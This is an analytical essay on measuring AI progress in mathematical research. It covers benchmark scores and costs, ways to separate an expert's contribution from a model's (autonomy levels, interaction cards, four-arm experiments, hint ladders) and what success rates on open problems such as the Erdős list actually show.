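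According to First Proof, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. With a single query per problem, Astra solved seven out of ten at less than $4 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved two fewer in June at about three times the price. ProofCouncil solved a net two more problems than Astra, at 52 times the total cost.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the harness's design because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the two systems used different models and tools. ProofCouncil could call GPT-6 Astra Pro as well as the standard model. No one has reported how many problems Astra would solve alone for the same money, which would buy about 50 attempts at each problem. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness does not guarantee an improvement.

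Humanize was the first system in the series to use an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its run cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. The referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This implies a lag of at least ten months in this kind of mathematics, whereas in May Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months across general AI benchmarks.

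One run of one harness is not enough to show that open-weight models as a group are so far behind. Kimi K3 might have done better with a better harness, and Humanize, like Siege, ran without web search. But these limitations do not easily explain such a large gap. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems without a harness, while Humanize solved none with one. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

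### How much a score out of ten shows

Ten problems are a small sample. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. Roughly speaking, each range contains the true success rates that would make the observed score unsurprising. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 60% would still solve nine or more out of ten about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%.

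The two systems' intervals overlap, but both attempted the same problems, so their results can be compared more directly. ProofCouncil alone solved three problems and Astra alone solved one. If the systems were equally good, each of these four problems would be equally likely to favor either system, and a split of 3–1 or 4–0 in either direction would occur in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 62.5% of the time. The third batch alone therefore gives little reason to believe that ProofCouncil is better. In June, ProofCouncil had also beaten its base model, by two problems to none among those it answered. Two results in the same direction make a real advantage more likely, but they do not show how large it is.

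The intervals account for chance but not for how people chose the problems. If authors and editors tend to pick certain kinds of problems, such as those with short proofs and little calculation, a larger sample chosen the same way would narrow the intervals, but they still wouldn't apply to the rest of mathematics.

### One problem per field

The second batch is a good test of breadth because it has one problem from each of ten specialties. A system that could handle only combinatorics, for example, could not have scored well. The batch is a much weaker test of depth, because each system had one attempt at one problem in each field.

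Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in its strong fields and 20% in its weak ones, and a given field is equally likely to be either. If the model solves the only problem tested from that field, the chance that the field is strong rises from 50% to 80%. This is evidence of strength, but a reader who concluded from every such success that the field was strong would be wrong one time in five.

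A score of seven out of ten also doesn't show how performance varies across fields. The model might solve 70% of the problems in every field, or every problem in seven fields and none in the other three.

A second problem in each field would make it much easier to tell these two models apart. The model with sharp strengths and weaknesses would get both problems right or both wrong in every field. The uniform model would do so in any one field with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so its chance of doing so in all ten would be less than 1%.

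The same reasoning applies to single failures. All four systems failed on Guth's problem, but three of them used GPT-5.5 Pro, so those three failures are not independent evidence. The failures also don't show that AI is weak at metric geometry, since another problem in the field might have been much closer to published work.

### Why the batches should not be pooled

ProofCouncil's two scores come from different systems, so a combined score of 15 out of 20 (75%, with a narrower interval of about 53% to 89%) would not describe either one. The June version used GPT-5.5 Pro, while the October version used GPT-6 Astra and had different models on its council. The problems and the definition of a correct solution also changed. Jiang and colleagues advise against a single success rate for these reasons.

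Comparing the batches to measure progress raises the same difficulty. The rise from GPT-5.5 Pro's score of five to GPT-6 Astra's seven probably reflects an improvement, because Astra also did much better on other tests. But the scores would exaggerate that improvement if the October problems were easier, and understate it if the longer proofs made them harder.

The organisers could separate the two effects by running one system on both sets. A newer model may have already seen the June problems, since First Proof published them with their solutions on 10 June. It would be cleaner to run GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems without web search. If it again solved five, the two sets would look about equally hard for it, although the comparison would be rough with only ten problems in each.

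## How can the model's contribution be separated from the expert's?

Experts took no part in the runs for First Proof's later batches, so the scores show what AI systems can do alone but not how much an expert adds. Elsewhere, mathematicians usually steer the model as it works, and a correct proof does not reveal who had the decisive idea. Researchers can divide the credit by recording what each side contributed, or by running an experiment that removes the expert or the model and measures how far the success rate falls. Records take little effort to keep, and some exist for famous results. Experiments with experts are expensive, but only an experiment can show how the expert or the model would have done alone.

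### Levels of autonomy

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, proposed labelling each AI-assisted result with a letter and a number. The letter shows how independently the AI worked, much like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The number shows how much the result matters to mathematics.

| Letter | Who supplied the core mathematics | Example |
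|---|---|---|
| H (primarily human) | People; the AI did minor work such as literature searches or routine proofs | A bound in a paper on decision algorithms |
| C (collaboration) | Both, each in an essential way | An inequality about networks |
| A (essentially autonomous) | The AI, without essential human intervention | A formula for "eigenweights", which are constants in arithmetic geometry |

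A result scored 0 would suit a contest or a student exercise, and a 1 is new but too slight for a professional paper. Most published research gets a 2. A 3 belongs in one of the five leading journals, and a 4 is a breakthrough on the scale of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Feng and colleagues rated none of their own results above 2, and only the eigenweights paper got A2.

The letter can depend on a guess about what people could have done. The algorithms paper needed a fact from number theory, and the number theorist Carlo Pagano proved a version that was good enough. Aletheia then found a sharper bound than any person or other AI system had produced. Feng and colleagues still chose H, because the AI's part of the paper was small and they judged that the human authors could have supplied it. That may be right, but the human authors had not found the sharper bound.

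An A also allows some human help. Several of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems received an A, although people corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them.

The person who assigns the letter may have an interest in the answer. AI companies gain from exaggerating what their systems did. Feng and colleagues add that mathematicians have a similar incentive, because a paper attracts far more attention if AI seems to have done much of it. A mathematician who gives the model most of the credit may therefore be acting out of self-interest rather than modesty.

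Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, use levels to describe how people work with AI instead of where a result came from. Level 0 is research without AI. At Level 1 a chatbot answers questions, at Level 2 an AI editor writes text or code, and at Level 3 an agent carries out tasks that the researcher assigns one at a time. At Level 4 the agent follows a research plan for hours or days. Their longest session ran for more than 20 hours without intervention. But the researcher first supplies a question, and often intuitions, failed strategies and promising directions. Time without intervention is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, because an agent can spend all of it on an idea it was given at the start.

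### Interaction cards

A single letter leaves out most of what happened, so Feng and colleagues also published "human-AI interaction cards" for three papers. Each card lists in order what people asked or did and what the AI returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

The card for the eigenweights paper is the simplest. Feng asked Aletheia to compute the constants for one family of algebraic groups, and it returned a correct solution. He then asked about two more families, and it adapted the same tools to each. The tools, from algebraic combinatorics, were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question. This is good evidence that the idea came from the AI, since those mathematicians could not have suggested tools they did not know.

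The cards for the two papers with a C show that the work was divided very differently. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo were studying independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two joined by a link. For the harder of their two questions, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and several key lemmas, and Lee and Seo worked out the details. In places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found their own proofs. The other paper began with Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051. Kevin Barreto and four co-authors generalised the result, then asked Gemini 3 Deep Think for a further generalisation that would be meaningful and interesting. It proposed one with only a heuristic argument. The mathematicians extended it again, proved it rigorously and found examples showing that it could not be improved.

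Cards can contain mistakes. The card for Lee and Seo's paper credits the easier question to Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the paper's text credits it to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Cards can also make the work look tidier than it was. Feng and colleagues say that the interactions were clean enough to fit on cards, but when they tried to repeat those behind the Barreto paper, the interactions were too messy to replicate exactly. The raw prompts and outputs are therefore more important to the record than the cards. For any result with a C or an A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

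The cards cover only successes. Lee and Seo's paper and the eigenweights paper grew out of a larger effort to test AI on research problems, and on most of those problems the AI made no progress by itself.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Jiang and colleagues' UCLA-led survey, *From Solvers to Research*, proposes a wider record covering the exact statement, the model and tools, the resources used, the intermediate results, every human intervention and the review history. It organises the evidence for a claim along six dimensions and turns these into a reporting checklist.

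The most famous recent collaboration shows what such a checklist can reveal. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check run on computers at the University of Waterloo, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a separate check by a group of mathematicians.

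| Dimension | Public evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | Rubinstein shows the five theorems as they stand in Lean and explains why they express the hypothesis and its generalisation |
| Is the proof correct? | Rubinstein's four checks found no errors, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| How did the work proceed? | Alpöge gives a dated timeline from 6 October to 16 November |
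| Can others repeat it? | Anyone can download the 175,187 Lean files and rerun Rubinstein's scripts |
| What did people contribute? | Alpöge describes his own part and Claude's |
| Is it new and important? | The result clearly is, but mathematicians are still studying which ideas in the proof are new |

There is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but much weaker evidence about who did what. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, which the proof meets to different degrees. Rubinstein has rebuilt the formal proof and, with help from three AI tools, begun to reconstruct the argument in ordinary mathematics. By 22 November his draft was 265 pages long, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not fully prove. Repeating the process that produced the proof would show how much Alpöge mattered, but that is much harder than rerunning a checker.

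By Alpöge's account, he and Claude both made essential contributions. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. In a long explanation quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to an analogous situation. The substitute turned out to be a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long to make it. Studying the primes up to X takes a chain of length √X, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of comparably impressive contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish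 line".

On this account the letter should be C, because Alpöge supplied a direction and Claude supplied steps he did not have. The number should be 4. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, took a similar view. In a newspaper report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he said that Alpöge seemed to have played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

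It is unclear exactly which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found the chain of transformations and Claude worked out its length. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy problem "led us" to the chain, which leaves open who thought of it. The prompts and outputs from that stage would settle the question. Alpöge, the only human witness to the work, also acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

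Some of the credit belongs to neither Alpöge nor Claude, because the timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

### An earlier result with a fuller record

In August 2026 Claude had proved a weaker result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. The paper names Claude as its author and states that the argument and its verification are Claude's own, but that Jarred Sumner, a member of Anthropic's staff, "posed the problem and guided the investigation". According to MindStudio, a company blog that relays Anthropic's account, Sumner is not a mathematician and mostly sent Claude encouragement. The word "guided" fits both his help and Alpöge's in November, so a reader could easily miss that only Alpöge's was mathematical.

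*How the one-half result was found*, Anthropic's 68-page annotated transcript, follows one of the Claude agents that worked on the problem. The agent received its instructions at 21:29, and at 23:48, after about 37 minutes of near silence, it wrote out the whole central argument in one go. It later listed the ways it might be wrong, starting with the worry that the result was too strong to be new. When it reported back, the coordinating agent at first thought the claim was probably wrong.

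This is far more informative than a card, because it shows when the argument first appeared and what came just before it. But it doesn't cover the whole history, because the agent's instructions already suggested an approach to bounding how many zeros of Riemann's zeta function violate the Riemann hypothesis by lying off the critical line. To decide who deserves credit for that approach, a reader has to trace the instructions back to their source.

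### What a record cannot show

A perfect transcript of the November work would show that Alpöge pointed Claude towards the toy problem, but not whether Claude would have got there without him. Claude might have found the same route on its next attempt, within the next thousand, or never.

People have tackled the Riemann hypothesis in three of the combinations of expertise and AI that an experimenter would want to compare. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked on it without AI for almost twelve years and released a long, unfinished proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, worked with Claude and got a weaker result. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude and got the full proof, which he released on the same day as Masullo's. Expertise may explain the difference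 between Sumner's result and Alpöge's, but Alpöge also worked months later, probably with a stronger version of Claude, and with OpenAI's October result available to him. One attempt of each kind, under such different conditions, is not enough to separate these causes.

Replaying saved prompts on a different AI system keeps the human's input fixed, so it can show how much the original system's design mattered. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts behind their research papers to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model as Aletheia and a similar amount of computing overall. Deep Think failed on all three eigenweights prompts, solved Lee and Seo's easier question but not the harder one, and found a usable bound for the algorithms paper, though a less sharp one than Aletheia's. The comparison favours Aletheia because Feng and colleagues chose prompts on which it had already succeeded.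 To measure the human's contribution, they would have had to keep the system fixed, remove everything from the prompts except the original question, and run the stripped prompts many times.

Such a replay is now difficult for the Riemann hypothesis because the proof is public. It would need a version of Claude trained before 20 November, with no web access and a budget comparable to Alpöge's.

### Four arms on the same problems

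The cleanest way to separate the contributions is to set the same problems under four conditions, or arms: an expert alone, the model alone, an expert with the model, and a non-expert with the model. Here is an invented set of results.

| Arm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 30% |
| Model alone | 10% |
| Expert with model | 60% |
| Non-expert with model | 18% |

The expert solves 60% of the problems with the model and 30% without it, so the expert's uplift is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. The model solves only 10% by itself, so it would be wrong to credit it with the full 60%.

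Even if the expert and the model never communicate, they should solve more problems between them than either does alone, because each will solve some that the other misses. If their successes are independent, at least one of them would solve 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% of the problems, and the remaining 23 percentage points come from working together. Perhaps the expert rejects a hopeless strategy early, or the model finishes a calculation that the expert had no time for.

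The 23-point figure assumes that the model and the expert succeed independently. If the model could solve only problems that the expert also solves, separate efforts would reach 30%, and collaboration would account for 30 points. If the two never solved the same problem, separate efforts would reach 40%, and collaboration would account for 20. Some problems are easier for everyone, so the two sets of successes probably overlap more than chance would predict, and 23 points is more likely to be too low than too high. Researchers can avoid the assumption by counting the problems that at least one of the two solved alone.

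One way to divide the 60 points between the partners is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each partner adds over the two orders in which they could join. The expert adds 30 points when joining first and 50 when joining the model, an average of 40. The model adds 10 points when joining first and 30 when joining the expert, an average of 20. This is a fair way to share credit, but neither number predicts how often that partner would succeed alone.

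The non-expert arm separates mathematical help from the other things a person does, such as rewording a prompt, asking for another attempt or telling the model not to give up. In the table, a non-expert raises the model from 10% to 18%. The expert with the model scores 50 points higher than the model alone, so a non-expert can supply 8 of those points and the other 42 need a specialist. A good harness might supply the 8 points automatically. If the non-expert arm reached 55%, the specialist would add only 5 points, and announcements that credited the specialist's guidance would be misleading.

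### Making the comparison fair

An expert who has solved a problem alone cannot then attempt it afresh with the model. Each problem therefore needs at least two experts with similar backgrounds, and the researchers should randomly assign who works alone and who works with the model. Each expert can work alone on half of the problems and with the model on the other half, so that a strong expert does not raise the results of only one condition.

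The expert should also have the same amount of time with and without the model. If an expert gets a week alone but two weeks with the model, the second week may explain much of the gain. If the expert calls the model 50 times on a problem, the model alone should get 50 attempts and an automatic checker to choose among them. Otherwise the expert will get credit for gains that repeated attempts could have produced.

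Referees should not know which arm a proof came from, and an incorrect proof should lower the score, as in First Proof's third batch. Uplift can be negative, because an expert who spends a week looking for the flaw in a plausible but false proof might otherwise have solved the problem alone.

The main obstacle is the number of problems needed. If each arm covered 40 problems and the results matched the invented table, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gain from collaboration would run from about 2 to 44 points, treating the arms as independent samples. With ten problems per arm, the size of a First Proof batch, it would run from about −19 to 65, which is compatible with collaboration doing harm. At a week per problem, the two expert arms with 40 problems each would take 80 weeks of specialists' time. Running the model alone costs far less, so researchers can run it many times on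 each problem and estimate its success rate much more precisely.

### A ladder of hints

A cheaper experiment replaces the expert with a fixed series of written hints, each giving away more than the last. The tester runs the model several times with no hint, then several times with the first hint, and so on. The first hint that lets the model succeed reliably shows which ability it was missing.

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that illustrates the idea. In each round, a gambler wins one coin with probability p and otherwise loses one, stopping when ahead or behind by certain fixed amounts. The task is to find the average number of rounds the game will last.

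| Hint | What the model is told | What was missing if this hint is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the problem | Nothing |
| Field | It is a problem about martingales, random quantities that neither rise nor fall on average | Recognising the type of problem |
| Method | Use the optional stopping theorem, which says that under suitable conditions a martingale's average value when the game stops equals its starting value | Choosing the tool |
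| Key lemma | If S is the gambler's lead after n rounds and r = (1 − p)/p, then both r^S and S − (2p − 1)n are martingales | Finding the right quantities |
| Outline | Use r^S to find the probability of stopping ahead, then S − (2p − 1)n to find the average length | Putting the steps together |

With the outline, only arithmetic remains. If p = 2/3 and the gambler stops when two coins ahead or two behind, then r = 1/2, and r^S starts at 1 and ends at 1/4 or 4. Its average at the end must still be 1, so the probability of finishing ahead is 80%. The average final lead is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 coins. The gambler gains an average of a third of a coin per round, so the game lasts 3.6 rounds on average. If a model fails even with the outline, it had trouble carrying out the steps, and no idea from an expert would have been enough.

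Most problems in *MathAdv* come with a multiple-choice question that tests the third rung directly by asking which theorem or approach is most useful. In the gambler problem, the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem. If a model chooses correctly but cannot finish the proof, the obstacle is something other than identifying the method.

The ladder measures a hint's value only if the tester takes some precautions. Each run needs a new conversation so that the model can't see earlier hints. Whoever writes the hints should do so before seeing any attempts, because a hint that responds to a particular mistake is a correction. Any hint also signals that the problem is solvable and worth pursuing, so as a control the tester can give some runs a true but useless remark of similar length and see whether that alone raises the success rate.

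A hint's value can also be expressed as the number of attempts it replaces. Suppose a problem has 50 plausible methods, only one works, and the model succeeds 60% of the time when it uses that one. If the model picks a method at random, it succeeds in 1.2% of its attempts, and a hint that names the method raises this to 60%. Without the hint, the model would need about 76 attempts for a 60% chance of at least one success. At the price of a single GPT-6 Astra query in First Proof's third batch, those attempts would cost about $270. The hint would be worth that much if software can recognise the correct attempt, and much more if a specialist has to check the attempts. If the right method is not among those the model would try, no number of attempts can replace the hint.

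### When hints help and when they hurt

Yuan and colleagues tested how hints affect formal proofs on *MathAdv*, a set of 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields, 298 of which have a statement in Lean. Without hints, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 21.9%, the best result among specialised provers, which are models trained to write formal proofs. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 10.6% and 10.9%. Hints about the reasoning, written in ordinary language, improved the general-purpose models' results but could make the specialised provers' results worse.

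One possible reason is that specialised provers learn mostly from formal statements and proofs, so a paragraph of advice is unlike most of what they saw in training. The advice may also push a prover towards an argument that is natural on paper but awkward in Lean. Yuan and colleagues found that models often had a promising approach but could not turn it into a valid formal proof, a problem that a hint about the approach would not fix.

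The result means that moving up a ladder of hints does not always produce a higher score. A tester who stops at the first hint that works, or assumes that the next would work at least as well, could misjudge the model, so it is safer to test every hint and report all the scores. The same hint can also help one model a lot and hurt another, so an expert's contribution has to be measured separately for each model. The models in this experiment were much weaker at formal proof than the best ones of late 2026, which may respond differently.

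### Testing by analogy

An expert can also help with an analogy prompt, which gives the model a solved problem from another setting and leaves it to transfer the idea. For the gambler, the tester could show how to find the average length of a fair game, where p = 1/2, and ask the model to adapt the solution to an unfair one. This gives away less than the key lemma, because the fair game uses a different martingale. Alpöge guided Claude in this way on the Riemann hypothesis, leading it from a toy problem to its counterpart in the real one. On a ladder of hints, an analogy prompt would probably rank between naming the field and giving the key lemma.

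Related problems can also help show whether a model needed coaching. Suppose a model proves a theorem after an expert suggests the main idea. The tester then opens a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the suggestion, and sets several unpublished problems that need the same idea. If the model solves most of them, it probably could have found the idea by itself. If it solves none of them but succeeds once the expert repeats the suggestion, the idea came from the expert.

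A model can fail a related problem just because the wording has changed. Yuan and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 of their problems to look different but need the same reasoning. One problem asked for a proof that all the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the rewritten version asked for a proof that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Without coaching on either version, most models solved the original problems substantially more often than the rewritten ones. A tester who uses related problems to detect coaching should therefore first measure how much the model's score drops on them after it has solved the originals without help.

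## What do success rates on open problems show?

Many of the results that made news in 2026 were announcements that a model had solved an open problem. They didn't come from a ladder of hints or a four-arm experiment, either of which can show what an expert adds. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator", because they often left out how many problems the model had tried.

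The number of problems tried can change what a result means. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had also tried other problems without success, and guessed that the solutions were at most 1–5% of the conjectures tried. If the true figure was 2%, and a failure cost as much as a success, the ten results took 500 attempts and about $100,000.

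The difficulty of the problems also matters. On Left to Solve, a website launched on 26 November, volunteers set their AI agents to work on tens of thousands of open problems. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many were to conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number patterns, and some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. The best model in *FrontierMath Erdős* solved two conjectures, which are probably worth more to mathematics than most of the 2,616.

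### Rates from whole lists

A few evaluations give both numbers.

| System | List | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems marked open | 4 | 0.6% |
| Formal proof search | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| Formal proof search | 492 OEIS conjectures in Lean | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
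| OpenAI's unreleased model | About 4,000 open problems | 372 with a solution or progress | 9% |

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Software screened the answers and experts judged the rest, so a correct proof that the software rejected would not have counted. Jiang and colleagues report that the project addressed 13 problems. For eight of them, it found a solution already in the literature, and the other five solutions looked new. Feng and colleagues count only four new solutions, probably because they exclude problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980. They exclude it because it is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The success rate is therefore 1.9% with the old solutions included, 0.7% with only the five that looked new, and 0.6% without problem 397.

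Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent that searches for formal proofs on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to a public library had written in Lean, and it resolved nine. Some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of the same problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine belong to seven problems, and the agent clearly settled four of those. A fifth now counts as solved, although the agent had to deal with several readings of the word "density". The other two are still open.

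A success rate depends on the choice of problems as much as on the system. The same agent proved 9% of the OEIS conjectures, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. Adamczewski and Bloom regard the mathematical significance of the OEIS conjectures as uncertain, and many may have received little attention before.

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. He required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 2 out of 68, it also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, but this result did not count because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices, above the $300 limit.

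Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts, for a total of 172. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the original run, and solved three more conjectures. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again. Still, most of the list seems to have been much too hard for Astra in September, and a somewhat larger budget would probably not have changed that.

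### OpenAI's October run

The largest evaluation is the run behind the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts cover 372 of about 4,000 problems. For most problems the model received a single prompt, which, according to Mowshowitz, told it to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to give up on open problems, and this form of elicitation addresses that tendency.

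Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution used as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The average covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used the same amount, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. The true cost may be higher, because a model can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue to its limit.

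The success rate depends on what counts as a success.

| What counts | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution (63% of the 372) | about 234 | 6% |
| A solution of special cases only (27%) | about 100 | 2.5% |

OpenAI itself sorted the results into full and partial solutions. Mathematicians are still reading the manuscripts, and OpenAI has already withdrawn a few. Fewer results have a complete formal proof. Hindustan Times reported 127, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, which would be about 156. Either count is 3–4% of the problems tried. This rate understates the model's ability because a correct proof may have no Lean version. It also overstates how many problems were solved, since a formal proof may cover only a special case.

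OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on. Without the full list, nobody can run another model on the same problems or check whether the list contained many variants of one question. Leech and colleagues note that 9% is well below the 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The October problems may have been harder, or OpenAI may have put less effort into each, but it has not published enough information to tell which.

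*Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics page, also criticizes the scale of the release. It argues that a company trying to improve its model would have learned more from a much smaller set of problems and used the results to produce more readable papers. On measurement alone, the criticism is right. If OpenAI had drawn 400 of the problems at random and the model had succeeded on 9%, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 7% to 12%. If OpenAI had published those 400 problems with every failure, outsiders would have learned more about the model than they can from 372 successes on a list they cannot see.

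### Grading importance in advance

First Proof's organisers collected difficulty estimates before the systems ran, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems also grades importance in advance. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers. The examples below come from the smaller pilot version, in which the contributors chose the ratings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes this pilot.

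| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and two independent teams have worked on it | Build a network that gives a lower bound on a certain Ramsey number (the size at which a given pattern becomes unavoidable) |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good | Construct surfaces with as many singular points as one likes, over a number system in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
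| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group, M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | Give an algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing would untie a knot |

When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lowest. Contributors to the pilot also estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. The estimates ranged from one week to ten years, though the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

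Epoch AI tests each new leading model four times on every problem, so it can miss many problems that a model solves only rarely. A program checks every answer, so the problems have to ask for a concrete object or an algorithm. This excludes most of mathematics and may favour AI.

Some of the problems may also be impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. Understanding AI reported in August that AI systems had between them solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. That was 6% of the whole list, but could have been as high as 10% of the solvable problems. Epoch AI does not publish a percentage for each model, and it removes problems once they are solved, so later models are tested on a different list.

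The pilot also came with a list, written before there were any solutions, of circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. These circumstances include a human supplying the main idea, an existing result that already contained most of the solution, a huge computer search, and a checking program that accepts an answer its author did not intend it to accept. Writing the list early makes it harder for sceptics to add objections after a success and for enthusiasts to ignore the ones already listed.

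### The most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 mentioned most often, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

The list counts solutions by AI systems and by people who relied heavily on them, and it leaves out the number of attempts, which must have been very large for problems this famous. It therefore doesn't give a success rate for any model. But the list does not depend on what AI companies chose to announce, and the comparison with earlier decades is a rough control. If 32 of the 100 had been ready to be solved without AI, people would probably have solved more of them before 2026.

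The analysis also tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Many conjectures are claims that every object of some kind has a certain property, so a single exception disproves them, and a machine that can try many candidates might be unusually good at finding one. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October run, 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Models therefore seem to prove general statements and find counterexamples in about the same proportions as people do.

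### Do models only solve easy, neglected problems?

Early in 2026 there was good evidence that the open problems models solved tended to be easy ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that mathematicians generally saw January's solutions to Erdős problems as low-hanging fruit. Feng and colleagues similarly found that most of Aletheia's four new solutions were quite elementary, even though the problems had been open for decades. Three of the four received the lowest possible score for importance.

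Success was also easier because many problems on the Erdős list needed only somebody's attention. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom started his website partly so that modern techniques could clear away the obscure problems and leave an interesting, difficult core. The list was already shrinking before the wave of AI solutions. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", or between five and six a month, though some of them had been solved years earlier. In the first months of the AI wave, AI tools helped to move about 100 more, and Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search.

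The claim began to fail in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Bloom has criticised using his whole list to measure AI progress because so many of its problems are obscure. But he and Adamczewski consider this result and the AI solutions of problems 146 and 183 different in kind. All three problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them.

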